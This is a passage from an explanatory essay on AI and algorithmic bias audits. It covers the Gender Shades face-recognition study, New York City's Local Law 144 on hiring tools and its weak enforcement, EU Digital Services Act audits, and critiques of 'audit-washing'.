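| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three audited companies released new versions within seven months. IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced theirs, so it very probably influenced at least those two. The researchers had not shared the test photographs, but their paper contained enough information for others to recreate the collection. Some of the improvement may therefore come from tuning to this test, and the products may do less well on other faces.

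The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had tested their products in 2017 and they may have improved just as much from a worse start. Kairos had also discussed Gender Shades publicly, so the study may have influenced a company it did not name. To measure the effect of naming, an auditor would have to test all the companies first, choose at random which to name, and compare the improvement in the two groups. The 2018 figures do show that low error rates had not become normal across the industry.

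The second test also checked the repairs. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of the rate Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers in which its product was more than 99% confident. A customer relying on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

A company can also fix the faults an auditor measured and leave related ones alone. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM created a new problem when it tried to collect more varied faces by taking photographs from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them.

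### A duty to publish, but not to repair

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by race, by sex and by the two combined, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men can therefore comply by publishing the result, although it may be breaking other discrimination laws.

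Many employers are not covered by New York City's AI hiring law because of how the city defines a covered tool. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Two employers can therefore use the same software on the same kind of applicant when only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. The law places no duties on the vendors that build most of the tools.

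In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied the law's effect a few months after it came into force. They had 155 students search for the required documents as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Across 391 employers, the searches and a follow-up survey turned up 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses.

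The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have sent their notices by email. Of the 26 companies that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". This also prevents anyone from measuring whether the law has reduced discrimination.

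Employers have a financial reason not to publish. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 a day for each violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing one, and a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8, the usual warning threshold, for two groups, and didn't reply when the researchers asked why.

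Nearly all the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined a larger collection of 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each audit reports many ratios. If every audit had 20 ratios and each ratio had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, 46% of audits would contain at least one such ratio.

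Missing data makes even the favourable ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. (The figures are invented.) If all 50 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from

45 / (100 + 50) = 30% to (45 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 63%,

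and the ratio anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.3. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the figure was 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that employers present as a clean result.

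### When the regulator waits for complaints

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Rejected applicants seldom know that the employer used software, let alone how much weight it was given, so few know enough to complain. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received two complaints about hiring tools during the period that the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined.

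The Comptroller reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and in December 2025 called its enforcement ineffective. The reviewers made test complaints to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

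The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how the results were posted. All 32 had published an audit, because the department took their names from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The check therefore missed employers that had published nothing.

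This is partly because the city gave the job to an agency that was not equipped for it. In June 2025 the agency's commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department could have asked the city's technology office for help, but the Comptroller found that it seldom did.

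An audit of a regulator also needs someone to act on it. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. So employers that publish nothing would remain about as hard to catch as before.

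In 2026 the department gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Algorithmic decisions are among his early priorities. In October he set out a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Law firms that sell compliance advice have an interest in predicting tougher enforcement, but a department with more analysts could at least do the searches that earlier officials said they couldn't afford.

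New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees, and a council bill would create an office with its own online portal for complaints about AI. None of this changes the definition that lets employers decide whether the law covers them.

Unlike New York's law, Connecticut's 2026 law, which takes effect in October 2027, does not require bias audits, but it does require employers to notify people about the tools and what data they use (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). Courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, so employers have a reason to test that New York's law does not give them, since a good audit may help them in court.

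### A duty to answer

The Digital Services Act closes some of these gaps for the largest online platforms and search engines. Each year an outside auditor assesses whether the platform complies and gives an opinion of positive, positive with comments, or negative. For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific changes and a time frame for them. The platform then has one month to adopt a report in which it explains how it will carry out each recommendation, or why it won't and what it has done instead.

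The platform must send both reports to the European Commission and a national regulator, and publish them within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential material from the public version, but the regulators get the full text. Unlike a New York employer, a platform therefore can't keep an unfavourable audit secret. It can still reject a recommendation, and the Commission then has to decide whether to investigate.

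Platforms published their first audits in late 2024. Brown noted that the auditors had few criteria for judging algorithms, so their recommendations and the platforms' published responses are likely to focus on whatever is easy to document. A platform can promise to update its records within a month, but a recommendation to reduce the harm its recommender system does to teenagers is of little use until someone decides how to measure that harm.

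The Commission can enforce the Act without an audit, using its own powers to demand information. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter, for misleading verification badges, a deficient archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits were published. Audits may still supply evidence for later cases.

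### Audits that lend unearned credibility

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a company look accountable without making it so. Some of the audits under Local Law 144 fit this description. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that had used a random number generator to invent applicants' scores. Random scores average about the same for every group, so such an audit would find little bias even in a badly biased tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, marked every result in green.

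An accurate audit can mislead in the same way. The law lets employers pool their data, so an employer may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If that employer sets a stricter cut-off score than the others, its selection rates may differ considerably from the published ones.

*The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on whether audits lead to change. It covers 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022, as well as the work of journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. It counts a check as an audit only if its purpose is to hold someone accountable. Even among these audits, results such as a product recall, a redesign, a ban or a change in company policy were fairly uncommon.

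According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), Birhane and colleagues found that audits outside universities often had more effect than academic ones. The paper's example is the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. The office could impose the penalty itself, so it did not need anyone else to act on its finding. But Birhane and colleagues chose the cases from outside academia as illustrations, and well-known successes are easier to find than ignored audits. Their work therefore gives no success rate for regulators or journalists to compare with that of academics.

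Birhane and colleagues also classify the auditors that platforms hire under the Digital Services Act as internal, because they have a contract with the company they audit. Most accountants would call them external. Auditors with a contract usually have better access than those without one, but they are less free to publish and campaign.

The main reply to the charge of audit-washing is that even a narrow audit leaves a record that other people can use. The audits under Local Law 144 changed little by themselves, but researchers listed them, the Comptroller used those lists to test the city's enforcement, and the department then agreed to improve. Shareholders and civil rights groups cited Gender Shades when they pressed companies to stop selling face recognition to the police. In June 2020, after large protests against racism, IBM left the market and Amazon and Microsoft suspended such sales.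 The protests were probably the more immediate cause, but campaigners already had the study's error rates to cite.

This reply holds only if the records survive and others can compare them. New York has no central archive, and some employers erased old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but without version numbers they often couldn't tell whether the figures changed because of the tool or the applicants. They left one report out of their dataset because it disappeared from the web before they saved a proper copy. They recommend that employers submit every audit to the regulator in a standard format, and that the regulator keep old and new audits on a public website.
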